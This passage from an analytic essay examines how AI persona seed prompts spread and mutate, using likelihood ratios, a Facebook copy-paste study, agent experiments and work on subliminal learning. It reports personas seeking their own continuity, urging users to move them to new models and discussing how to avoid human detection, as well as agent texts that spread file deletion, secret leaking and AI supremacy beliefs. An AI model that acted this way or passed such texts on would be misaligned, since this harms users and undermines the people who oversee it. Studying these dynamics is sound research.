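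Their separation score is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Every model scored above 1, but the score as defined can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. Only Gemini Flash, at 4.08, scored far above 2. The repeated runs are more convincing, because a model restarted with a different random seed ended up in much the same region.

When different models debated, they also picked up each other's style. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which began to comment on the debate itself as Haiku did, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Style can therefore pass from one model to another in conversation without either copying a prompt. Two personas that have talked to each other on a forum may be alike for this reason.

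### How much a shared feature is worth

We can calculate how much these habits weaken the evidence. Suppose an older seed and a newer one share a feature, such as a theme or a name. Let p be the probability that the feature would appear in a comparable seed unconnected to the older one, and suppose a feature has a 0.9 chance of surviving when someone copies a seed.

If the newer seed descends from the older one, it can have the feature in two ways. Either the feature survived, with probability 0.9, or the copyist lost it and it arose again independently, with probability 0.1 × p. If the seeds are unrelated, the probability is just p. The likelihood ratio compares the two cases:

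likelihood ratio = (0.9 + 0.1p) / p

To use it, multiply the odds of descent before looking at the feature by this ratio. The table starts from odds of 1 to 100:

| Probability of arising independently (p) | Likelihood ratio | New odds of descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.04 | about 1 to 100 |
| 0.53 | 1.8 | about 2 to 100 |
| 0.23 | 4 | 4 to 100 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 9 to 1 |

The first two values of p are Kimi K2.5's rates for consciousness under the original and reworded requests, and the third is its rate for resonance under the reworded request. Shared references to consciousness are therefore almost no evidence of copying, and shared references to resonance are weak evidence. Sharing a feature that arises independently in only one in a thousand prompts makes an initially unlikely connection probable.

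The survival rate of 0.9 is invented, but it affects the ratio much less than p does. If half of features survived copying, the ratio for the rarest feature would fall from 900 to about 500, and the ratio for the most common one would still be close to 1.

If the newer seed lacks the feature, the formula gives a ratio of 0.1 whatever the value of p, so the odds of descent fall to a tenth of what they were. That reduction is too large for features in a passage that people often cut. Each kind of feature needs its own survival rate, but nobody appears to have measured these rates for seeds.

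The calculation assumes that p comes from prompts of the same kind, written with the same sort of model. It also compares descent with no connection at all. Two seeds descended from a lost third seed would also share a rare name, so a ratio of 900 is good evidence of a connection but doesn't show which seed came first.

The researcher must also choose the feature before looking for matches. In a collection of 10,000 unrelated prompts, a feature with a probability of 0.001 would turn up in about ten of them by chance. Those ten form 45 pairs, and someone who noticed only that feature would see each pair as related.

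### Features that come as a set

Several shared features make a stronger case than one if they are independent, because their ratios can then be multiplied. Three independent features with a ratio of 4 each would give 64. But suppose the features are the words "resonance", "frequency" and "echo", and a model that writes one always writes the other two. All three words then arise without a common ancestor as often as one of them does, so the combined ratio is still 4, and multiplying would exaggerate the evidence sixteenfold.

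Persona language is especially likely to appear in groups of related themes. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a model asked to show one trait imitates the kind of character who has it, including that character's other traits. Papadopoulos and colleagues found signs of this inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts containing the six themes with its activity on plain versions of the same prompts. In both models, the difference resembled the internal patterns for personas such as an oracle, an echo and something "eldritch". If the themes are parts of one character, an analyst who treats each theme as separate evidence counts the same evidence several times.

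When people copy a prompt, they may also keep or delete a whole paragraph containing a strange name, a slogan and a row of symbols, so the three features appear or disappear together. It is safer to count them as one feature and ask how often the whole combination arises without copying.

### What to look for instead

The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that serves no purpose, such as the spelling "Lanturn" or a list numbered 1, 2, 3, 5. A shared mention of awakening is weaker evidence, because chatbots asked for a mystical persona could produce it independently.

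An arbitrary name is also useful, provided that models don't tend to generate it. Lopez found that personas very often called their self-awareness "The Flame", marked it with the alchemical symbol for fire and gave their users the title "Flamebearer". A seed with all three resembles many others, so these features are weak evidence of which one it came from. If the persona is instead the keeper of a lighthouse with an invented name, and the same lighthouse appears in another seed, the two seeds are much more likely to be connected.

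Odd formatting needs the same check. The reader of Lopez's essay who had spent months in an altered state reported that the chatbots put emoji or alchemical symbols in their headings and used bold and italics strangely. Formatting that a model produces whenever it takes on such a persona is no better evidence of a common ancestor than shared themes are. Better evidence would be an oddity that both prompts share, such as a stray mark at the start of the third line or an unclosed bracket.

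### Measuring how often features arise without copying

Researchers can estimate p by asking many models to write persona prompts without showing them an existing one. They would count how often each theme, name and formatting habit appears, alone and in combination, and compare the seeds from Reddit with these base rates. The generated prompts needn't include an instruction to spread, because the comparison concerns only the persona's language.

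The requests should vary, because a few words can change the rates a lot, as the Kimi K2.5 results show. One could ask for a chatbot that has just woken up, another for a wise companion, and a third for something plain such as a lighthouse keeper. Web search and memory must be off so that no seed can enter unnoticed. Some of the prompts should come at the end of long conversations, since Claude's habits became stronger as conversations went on.

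Ideally, the comparison would include the models that people were using when the seeds appeared, above all GPT-4o. If researchers can no longer run it, they could use outputs saved before it was retired, as long as the preceding conversation survives too. Models whose training ended before 2025 would help show which themes existed before the spiral posts. People also write seeds themselves, so the comparison should include mystical writing that people produced without a chatbot's help.

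Showing that a feature is rare takes a large sample. If a name doesn't occur in any of 100 test prompts, the upper limit on its true rate is still about 3%, which guarantees a ratio of only about 30. If it doesn't occur in any of about 3,000 prompts, the limit falls to 0.1%, which justifies a ratio of 900. A model can write 3,000 short prompts cheaply, but the limit applies only to the models and requests in the sample.

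This control could also help settle Lopez's question about "ache". Researchers would ask models what the end of a chat is like for them, without using "ache" or anything close to it, and count how often the word appears in the answers. If GPT-4o and other models often chose it, two personas could both use it without having anything else in common. If they almost never did, the word's spread through hundreds of posts would be hard to explain without copying, and it would be worth looking for the earliest post that contains it.

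## Which variants persist and why

Copying can explain how a word such as "ache" reached hundreds of posts, but not why that word did better than others. One possible reason is selection, in which people or models favour some variants over others. Another is random drift, in which one variant outgrows another by luck. Both can produce the same numbers of copies, so to tell them apart a researcher also needs to know how the copies are related.

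### Selection and luck

Suppose that two variants of a seed have 100 copies each. Three rounds of copying later, the first has 800 copies and the second has 200. The first variant's relative advantage in each round, s, is

s = ln[(800/100) / (200/100)] / 3 = ln(4) / 3 ≈ 0.46

The first variant doubled each round, while the second grew by about 26%. The ratio of their growth factors, 2 to 1.26, is about 1.6, or e^0.46.

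Luck is a poor explanation for such a large gap. Suppose that people make one copy at a time and are equally likely to use any existing copy as their source. Two equally good variants that start with 100 copies each and reach 1,000 between them will usually end up with between 440 and 560 each. Luck matters far more when numbers are small. If each variant starts with one copy and they reach ten between them, every split from 9–1 to 1–9 is equally likely, so four times in nine the split will be at least as uneven as 8–2. Every new variant starts with a single copy, so luck strongly affects which ones spread at all.

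The calculation for the larger numbers assumes that people choose their sources independently. But suppose that 600 of the first variant's 700 new copies came from one post by an account with a large following. Without that post, the variant would have grown from 100 to 200 copies and had no advantage over its rival. A forum that pinned one version could have the same effect. The account's owner may have picked the first variant because it was better, but one person's choice is weak evidence of this.

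In a stemma, those 600 copies would all branch from one point. If the copies are identical, only dates, links or comments can show that they do. A simple check is to leave out each variant's largest branch and recalculate the advantage. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from a single event.

Repeated success on separate branches is much better evidence of selection than success on one. Suppose people added the same closing line to a seed on ten branches, and on nine of them the version with the line left more copies than its closest relative without it. If the line made no difference, nine or more successes out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time. The branches must be separate, though, because if one popular account promoted the line on all ten, they count as a single event.

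The evidence that a line helps a prompt spread is stronger if the line appeared alongside different changes each time. A misspelling can become common because it is in the same copy as a line that people like. Geneticists call the equivalent effect hitchhiking. If the two changes appear together on only one branch, nobody can tell which of them helped the prompt spread.

### Copied status updates on Facebook

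Before Facebook had a Share button, people spread status updates by copying and pasting them into their own. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento et al., 2014) traced 4,087 families of these updates, with more than 460 million copies, between April 2009 and October 2011. The study compared each post with earlier posts by the user's friends and treated the one with the closest wording as the likely source. Nobody has a similar record of who could have seen which seed prompt.

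The main example was an update that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Users copied one early version more than 470,000 times. They copied another version, which began with "thinks that" so that it would read as a sentence after the user's name, 60,000 times. The mutation rate, the share of copies that introduced a change, was 11%.

The researchers compared the families with the Yule process, a model in which only luck matters. Every copy is equally likely to be the source of the next one, and a fixed share of new copies starts a new variant. When changes are rare, the proportion of variants with exactly y copies is

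1 / [y(y + 1)]

Luck alone would produce a few very popular variants and many variants with few copies. Half of all variants would have one copy, a sixth would have two, and one in a hundred would have at least 100. For large y, the proportion of variants with y copies would fall roughly as 1/y². The real updates matched this pattern very closely. In 121 of the 123 families with more than 100,000 variants, the distribution followed a power law, with an average exponent of 2.01.

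Adamic and colleagues also measured how unequal the variants were in popularity, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all variants are equally popular and 1 if there is only one. For a low mutation rate μ, the Yule process predicts a coefficient of (1 − μ) / (1 + μ), or 0.80 for the health care update. In 876 families that spread almost entirely between friends, the coefficient fell as the mutation rate rose, with a correlation of −0.97. The correlation weakened to −0.60 in families that spread more through other channels, because it was harder to tell who had copied whom, as it would be in a study of seeds.

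A good fit doesn't prove that only luck was at work, since other processes can produce similar distributions. The researchers therefore looked for wording that did well again and again. For each sequence of four words, they divided the average number of copies of variants that contained it by the average for variants of the same update that didn't. These are some of the highest ratios:

| Phrase | Ratio | Families |
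|---|---|---|
| see how many people | 2.85 | 25 |
| paste if you agree | 2.84 | 25 |
| please post this as | 2.59 | 23 |
| if you love your | 2.00 | 21 |
| post if you agree | 1.79 | 67 |

These phrases had the highest ratios among many, so luck probably inflated some of them. Four other phrases give a fairer test because the researchers chose them for being widespread, and each appeared in more than 200 families. All four were instructions to repost, such as "copy and paste this", and each had a ratio above 1.4.

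Age may explain part of this advantage. Older variants have had more time to gather copies, and a variant without the instruction may just be a recent copy that lost its ending. The ratios do not adjust for either possibility. The last four words of the most popular variant survived in only 50% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four and 70% for four in the middle. The middle of a seed may survive more often than its ending because of how people select text with a mouse, regardless of what they think of the wording.

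Some successful phrases also moved between families. Updates in 144 families included a taunt of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who ... will". These variants averaged about 11 copies, compared with 7 for variants overall. In 102 of the families, the person who introduced the taunt had already used it in another update or had a friend who had, so it could spread to new families without being reinvented each time.

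A variant can also last because it suits one group. People who posted the health care versions averaged −0.87 on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), while those who posted versions attacking "Obamacare", President Obama's health care reform, averaged 0.96. People who posted a joke version about beer averaged 0.22. If a seed did badly on one forum and well on another, an overall count would hide the difference.

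A few families did not fit the pattern. In one, an update asked people to add their place of birth, so many users from the same city produced identical variants without copying each other. Such convergence can make a variant look successful when few people have passed it on. A phrase that chatbots often produce by themselves could mislead a researcher in the same way.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) criticises the study for considering the Yule process only at very low and very high mutation rates. The study's formulas cover only those extremes, but Adamic and colleagues also simulated the rates in between. The 2018 paper also says that Share buttons have made copying and pasting obsolete. That matters less for seeds, because users still have to paste a seed into a chatbot to run it.

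People also run a seed on a model, which they can't do with a status update. A variant may spread because it reads well as a post or because people like the persona it produces. Nobody appears to have measured these two effects separately.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can test variants side by side instead of inferring their quality from their history. After the 20-hop chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues tried surviving versions of three of the texts on fresh agents, with 50 encounters each. For two of the texts, some changed versions spread better than the original. This is stronger evidence of selection than survival in the chain, where only 20 pairs of agents met at each hop and a version could have lasted by luck. But in 50 encounters, a version with a true success rate of 60% can easily score from 46% to 74%, so the highest-scoring of several versions may have come out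 ahead by chance.

The researchers also tested whether the recurring themes, such as resonance and consciousness, helped a text spread. For the coding team, they had a model rewrite each text without the themes. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, they also made versions that focused on two of the themes. Both kinds usually spread less well than the originals, but the versions without the themes did worse, especially when the belief was harmful.

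In the agent chains, texts that promoted harmful beliefs again tended to spread less well when the themes were removed, although one about American dominance spread better. For texts that demanded an action, removing the themes made no consistent difference. Some texts that the researchers developed from scratch, telling the model to avoid the themes, also spread well.

A text spread in 55% of encounters when the agent stored it in SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions, but in only 17% when it was stored only in other files. Most of the gap arose because agents didn't share the text, for example because they never mentioned it. This happened in 23% of encounters when the text was in SOUL.md and 68% when it was in other files. When agents did share the text, the success rates were closer, at about 71% for SOUL.md and 55% for other files.

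However, the agents chose where to save the text, so those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been less convinced by it. Among chatbot users, the nearest equivalent to SOUL.md is the custom instructions that some services add to every chat. A spore in a saved document has no effect until the user pastes it into a chat, so personas in custom instructions might last longer, but this is a guess based on the agent results.

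Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because those carrying a text turned to old project files and didn't pass it on. Agents with no defined character or task were more susceptible. When the opening prompt presented the meeting as part of a social network, newcomers trusted the messages less and the infection rate fell substantially.

A brief warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the action texts completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its own file. The researchers then spent 15 generations trying to develop texts that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 texts got beyond one hop. The warning was to watch for requests to pass something on, and the texts depended on such requests. A seed that people share because they like it may not contain such a request, so the warning might be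 less effective against it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for spread outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among posts collected up to March 2026, they found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start such spread, from roughly 400 accounts. The clearest example asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. It produced a large cluster of similar posts, but most came from seven accounts that posted at regular and closely matched intervals. Some other agents reposted the invitation, but activity died out soon after the seven accounts stopped.

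Counting copies alone would have made this invitation look very successful. The researchers found only one partial exception, a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose posts continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, though some of the interest may have come from the agents' human owners.

### Predictions from parasitology

*Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) predicts which personas will last. According to Pollak, Raymond Douglas extended Lopez's comparison with parasites. Douglas starts from a trade-off in biology. A parasite can gain by taking more from its host, but it loses if the host dies before passing it on. How much harm it can do and still spread therefore depends on how it gets from host to host.

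Douglas considers how four routes of spread might affect the harm a persona does to people. A persona that depends on a long private relationship needs a user who keeps coming back, so it should tend to do less harm. One that spreads through public posts needs its user to function only long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention. One that spreads by getting into future models' training data needs nothing from the user after the upload. When personas spread directly between AI systems, there is no selection against harming people, though Douglas is unsure whether harm would follow.

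The first prediction is that variants will specialise by route within about a year. Some would suit Reddit and others Discord, and some would maintain long relationships while others burned out quickly. Douglas calls this probably the easiest prediction to prove wrong. Finding that the personas still had the same behaviour, style and audience in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and finding that individual personas mixed several routes would count against the usefulness of the parasite comparison. Douglas adds that a small population might not go through enough rounds of copying for specialisation to show.

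Douglas also expects personas to keep seeking continuity, arguing for AI rights, sharing seeds and forming pairs with users, because these habits help them spread in any model. Douglas expects their spirals and alchemical symbols to change more easily, but acknowledges that the spiral may be useful in itself and that Christianity has kept some of its outward features for thousands of years.

If companies train models against these personas or filter their posts, Douglas expects subtler versions and new symbols to appear, perhaps within months. Douglas's last prediction is that there will be more very mild cases of harm and fewer moderate ones, while severe cases continue. Douglas is least sure of this prediction and doesn't predict whether the overall rate of harm will rise or fall.

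Douglas also lists ways the comparison with parasites could fail, besides the free mixing of texts. Unlike a parasite, a language model can reason about what might work. Parasites adapt to their hosts over long periods, but companies replace models within months, which could favour personas that work in many models or wipe out whole lineages. People can also redesign the models and platforms that the personas depend on.

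Readers disagreed about how much of this is evolution. One argued that natural selection has nothing to act on, because models come from training and don't reproduce. That may be true of the models, but people copy seeds and change them, and some versions are copied more than others. Another reader thought that an AI able to improve a message directly wouldn't need selection. Douglas replied that any one AI would probably explore only a small part of the possibilities, and that much of the improvement would still come from selection.

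### How the predictions had fared by December 2026

The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 was the largest change in the personas' environment. Spiral posts fell sharply afterwards, though some of the decline came earlier. According to a comment under Douglas's essay, only about half of the cases first tracked were still active in December 2025. Another commenter took the lack of new cases at scale as evidence that the behaviour came from simple habits trained into GPT-4o rather than from a persona that could move between models.

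The sharp fall after the retirement fits that view, but it also fits Douglas's warning that lineages may die out when companies replace their host models. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare seeds from before and after the retirement. If selection was occurring, wording that works in newer models should be more common in the later seeds on several branches.

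Users' attachment complicates the comparison with parasites. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, reports that people often experience the loss of an AI companion as a bereavement. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with such companions, found that about 27% of discussions concerned model updates and loss. Some members reported successfully moving a companion to GPT-5. A persona may therefore last because its user works to preserve it, even if its text is no more likely than others to spread to other users.

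Only scattered reports are available for the main test, which is whether the personas still look uniform. TechRepublic describes similar language and themes across unrelated accounts, several platforms and models from different companies. Such uniformity would count against specialisation, but TechRepublic's report mostly looks back at 2025.

*An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, November 2026) introduces an interview with the journalist Sam Kestenbaum about Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. The spirits have names such as Nova and Verya, and one man has a Reddit board devoted to Verya, whom he says he heard for years before ChatGPT existed. Kestenbaum found that people at a New Age fair in Los Angeles saw the machine as a new way to reach spirits that had always been there, not as something alive.

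This could be a variant adapted to a different audience, as Douglas predicted. It could equally be an older spiritual practice, not descended from the spiral seeds, that now involves a new tool. If it does descend from them, the change in belief fits poorly with the second prediction, because people who don't think the machine is alive have little reason to campaign for its rights. Nobody appears to have measured whether such behaviour has outlasted the spirals and symbols.

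The lack of visible specialisation is only weak evidence against selection. If a round of copying takes two weeks, the roughly ten months between February and December 2026 allow about 20 rounds. A variant with the advantage of 0.46 from the earlier example would grow from 1% of copies to half in about ten rounds, so it should have become obvious. With an advantage of 0.05, the same rise would take about 92 rounds, or three and a half years.

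Many posts may not have led to even one further round. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which relays a report by The Verge, says that many of these accounts drew little or no engagement. Some users seemed to be writing more for future training data than for living readers, but this does not show that their posts affected any later model.

There is little evidence of adaptation to countermeasures. The withdrawal of GPT-4o was a weak test because it removed a host model rather than targeting particular wording. Lopez had already found personas using coded messages and discussing how to avoid human detection, but that was in 2025, before the prediction. Fifteen generations of texts failed to overcome a simple warning, which is slight evidence against rapid adaptation, though only for AI agents in a laboratory.

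The predicted split between mild and severe harm is even harder to check, because people disagree about the baseline. Pollak credits Lopez with the insight that many cases appeared benign and that psychosis was the exception. But in a comment under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said she couldn't honestly write that most cases were not harmful. Both may be right, since a persona can harm someone without causing psychosis. Douglas also acknowledges that nobody hears about the mildest cases, so a survey of public posts would miss many of them. Testing the prediction would take repeated surveys of ordinary chatbot users, with the same measure of harm each time.

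## How a persona passes from one model to another

A persona that first appeared in GPT-4o could outlast that model's retirement only by reaching another model. This can happen in four ways. A person can paste the same prompt into the other model, or can move a spore or memory file there. An AI agent can pass the text on in a message. A company can also train a later model on data that includes writing about the persona. The first three routes usually leave some copied wording behind, but the fourth may leave none.

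### Pasting a prompt into another model

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports that users fairly often moved a persona from ChatGPT to another model, and that the persona often seemed to suggest the move. CivAI lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and other ChatGPT models as destinations. Neither source gives the number of people who tried or how often they failed, and people have little reason to post about failures.

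A persona is easiest to trace when people reuse the same prompt, unchanged, on different models. Researchers can compare the copies as usual, and the posts that share them may name the models. If dated posts mention GPT-4o in April, Claude in June and DeepSeek in July, the prompt probably reached the models in that order. But a post may name the model that wrote the prompt instead of the one that ran it.

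The user can also carry the persona to a new model without pasting anything. Someone who has talked to "Lantern" for months may call the new chatbot Lantern and answer its ordinary replies in Lantern's style, which gives the model text in that style to continue. Lopez found users who described several models as "waking up" at about the same time, but no direct reports of this from people who hadn't already used ChatGPT, with the possible exception of the man who seems to have used only DeepSeek. This is what one would expect if users carried the persona over, but it is weak evidence because most chatbot users had probably tried ChatGPT anyway.

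### Moving a spore or memory file

A spore describes one persona, so it tends to contain details that are unlikely to arise twice. If a persona in Claude and another in DeepSeek share an invented name, the date of a first conversation and a private joke, both almost certainly come from the same file or user. But most owners keep their spores private, and a researcher may see only what the persona posts. Lopez thinks some of the symbol strings in these posts serve as "mini-spores" for a particular persona. An unusual string that appears in posts from two models is good evidence of a link, although one person may just be using both.

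Agents can also get identical files from a common source. Some Moltbook posts promoting Crustafarianism included an installation command that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory files with the group's text. Papadopoulos and colleagues found fewer than ten posts by other agents that repeated the command. Any agents that ran it would have matching files without exchanging a message. In a stemma, the files should all branch from the download rather than form a chain.

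The same file can have very different effects in different models. In one test on a mock social network, software replaced the SOUL.md file with an exact copy, so agents could not reword it. The text passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4. It did not spread with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Messages between agents

A complete message log shows who sent each message and who received it. Without one, a researcher has to trace a message by its wording, which agents often change as they retell it. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept full logs, but within each run their agents apparently all used the same model. Their results therefore show which models accept a text, but not what happens to it when it passes from Gemini to Claude. The results also concern beliefs and actions, and an agent can adopt a belief without taking on a new persona.

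Both the model and the text's content affected whether a text spread. The table compares two beliefs the researchers tested in the coding team with the action texts they tested in the agent chains. The AI supremacy text called for AI systems to dominate humans, and the AI welfare text called for protections for AI systems.

| Model | AI supremacy | AI welfare | Action texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
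| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| GPT-5.4 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted about as often as by Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Haiku 4.5, the oddest case, rejected openly harmful beliefs but passed on all four action texts, including the one that deleted files. It did resist a fifth text, meant to make agents leak secrets, that had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

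When the researchers put an action text in the SOUL.md file of an agent running Sonnet 4.6, the agent removed it and warned the other agent. The researchers could not develop even a harmless action text that spread with this model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md file contained no real instructions. Both models treated self-copying as a problem, whatever else the text asked for.

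Papadopoulos and colleagues think capability alone is a poor predictor of how well a model resists, citing GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 is a capable model, but it accepted the action texts about as readily as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Other results do suggest that more capable models resist better, including the AI supremacy results and those for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. What a company has trained its model to refuse may matter more than capability.

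A low score doesn't always mean that a model resisted. In the AI welfare test, DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its memory file, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of ability. They had developed most of the texts on Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5, so other models may have scored lower because nobody had adapted the texts to them. That can't explain the result for Sonnet 4.6, since the researchers tried to adapt texts to it and failed.

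### Sydney and the training data of later models

A persona can also reach a new model through its training data, without anyone supplying the original prompt. The best-documented example is Sydney, a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and became famous for its apparent sincerity and its unusual attitude to humans. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, describe it as largely an accident, caused by a long, strange system prompt and probably also by imperfect training and a badly chosen sampling method, the rule for picking each word from the model's predictions. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks, but by then Sydney's conversations had spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers, and they became part of later models' training data.

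To study how models write about humans and AI, Milička and Bednářová built a public collection of fables. Each model wrote under three conditions:

- The default persona had no system prompt.
- "Classic Sydney" had the original Bing prompt, which had leaked. It contains many restrictions, including a ban on revealing the name Sydney.
- "Memetic Sydney" had a system prompt of three words, "You are Sydney".

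The request was always for a very long children's fairy tale about two animals, with a hidden metaphor. There were six topics: human–AI coexistence, AI–human coexistence, the ideal relationship between two AIs, the ideal relationship between two humans, the model's own situation, and anything the model thought important for the child. The first two differ only in word order, in case that changed the point of view. The animals came from a set of seven, including an octopus, a shark and a hedgehog, which gives 21 possible pairs. With 12 models, the planned total was 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts.

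However, the paper lists only 11 model names. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the technical identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that entry may be two entries merged by mistake.

The models sometimes refused to write a fable. They refused most often with the original Bing prompt, when Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable. With this prompt, every model had trouble with the topic of its own situation and wrote shorter texts.

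The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of the sampling method. Newer models don't have that fault, but Milička and Bednářová found the same repetition in fables these models wrote as Memetic Sydney. In one fable by Claude Sonnet 4.5, two characters make matching lists of short confessions, such as that they are confused or overwhelmed. If the models learned this habit from old Sydney texts, a technical fault from 2023 has become part of the character.

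But this is a single example, and both fairy tales and chatbots are often repetitive. A fairer test, which the public collection makes possible, would count repeated phrases in the same model's fables with and without "You are Sydney". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 would be a useful comparison because they belong to the generation that Microsoft could have used for the original Sydney. If they became just as repetitive when called Sydney, newer training data could not be the reason.

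The collection shows that later models can write as a character called Sydney when given only the name. It doesn't show how faithful the imitation is, because the original version of the model is no longer available and the paper doesn't systematically compare the fables with surviving Sydney conversations. It also doesn't show which documents the models learned from, which could include genuine conversations, newspaper reports, or people's jokes and stories about Sydney.

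The Bing prompt for Sydney is long and distinctive, so its copies are easy to recognise. "You are Sydney" is harder to trace because it is so short that two people could write it independently, and nearly everything that makes the persona recognisable is in the model. The remaining evidence is the persona's style and the dates of the documents and of the model's training. Style is useful only after checking how often the same traits appear without that persona. For instance, the models often made the octopus stand for AI, and sometimes named it Loom, whichever persona they were writing as.

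### How much writing it takes to change a model

Lopez writes that many spiral manifestos were openly meant to get these ideas into future models' training data, and she advises AI companies to remove such texts. Whether this seeding works depends on how much training on text about AI changes a model's behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The study is good evidence that descriptions of AI can shape how a model behaves. But the researchers deliberately raised the share of such documents, so the study doesn't show that a few thousand Reddit posts would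 make a difference in a much larger training set.

Much less text may be enough to teach a model a false fact. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Chatbots later told people who asked for medical information that the condition was real. The essay presents this as a case of an idea passing into later models. But a chatbot with web search could have found the papers without being trained on them, so the test would need to be repeated with search turned off. A disease with a name and a few symptoms is also much less to learn than a character.

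Dates can sometimes rule out training data as the route. Spiral posts became common in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and described its "spiritual bliss" conversations in May. The posts had hardly any time to affect the model's training, so any likeness between them and those conversations probably has another cause.

If a persona did get into a model's training data, that model's output could become training data for the next one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied whether this would make a trait stronger each time. One of their seven traits, "bliss", closely resembles the spiral personas, and an example response mentions the Spiral, the Flame and a "dyad". They trained a model on examples of a trait, had it write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the cycle.

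Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When the training examples were documents, which is closer to how a model would encounter spiral posts, only 12 of 270 runs across three traits showed a clear increase. A trait grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. Those answers also tended to become short and repetitive. The experiments were small compared with the training of a commercial model, but they suggest that a persona could persist in training data without becoming dominant.

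### Traits that pass without any matching words

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an even less visible route, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment, which starts with a "teacher" model whose system prompt gives it a preference, such as a love of owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

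*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists several models in which researchers have found subliminal learning, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues found that LoRA makes the effect stronger but isn't essential. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. With up to a million sequences, students trained on all their weights also picked up preferences.

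The effect is much weaker between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two student models on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama 3.1 8B student named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

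*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a persona passes from teacher to student because the teacher's system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to make the same shift. A direction taken from one version of the model OLMo 3 also helped predict another version's output, but this did not happen between different model families.

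A text lineage would miss this route because the student never sees the prompt, and the numbers share no words with it. Even someone looking for the trait itself could overlook the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could lead the student to prefer another. These changes formed clusters among the colours, so they were not simply random.

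Preferences pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose, but this may be because traces of the preference remain in the wording. Feng and colleagues examined answers from a teacher that preferred Catholicism, after earlier researchers had removed every reference to it they could detect. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When Feng's team generated new answers and filtered them with a stricter judge, students with the smallest add-on named Catholicism about half as often. An analyst could find such traces by counting words, but not by looking for copied passages.

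Nobody appears to have shown that a spiral persona has passed from one model to another through subliminal learning. Such a transfer is more plausible between two models built from the same base than between GPT-4o and Claude. Subliminal learning happens during training, so it can't explain a persona that appears minutes after someone pastes a seed.

### Does a prompt carry the persona or trigger it?

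When the same seed prompt brings out similar personas in two models, there are two possible explanations. The prompt may supply the character, which any capable model can then play. Or the prompt may trigger a persona that each model already tends to produce, in which case many other prompts would also bring it out.

Sydney fits the second account better. Three words can't describe a whole character, so the models must have supplied the rest. The long Bing prompt also shows the limits of the first account. Milička and Bednářová say it can't recreate the original Sydney even on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the available versions differ from those Microsoft used. But Sydney is unusually famous. A model couldn't supply the name and history of a persona that exists only in one user's spore, so the spore has to include them.

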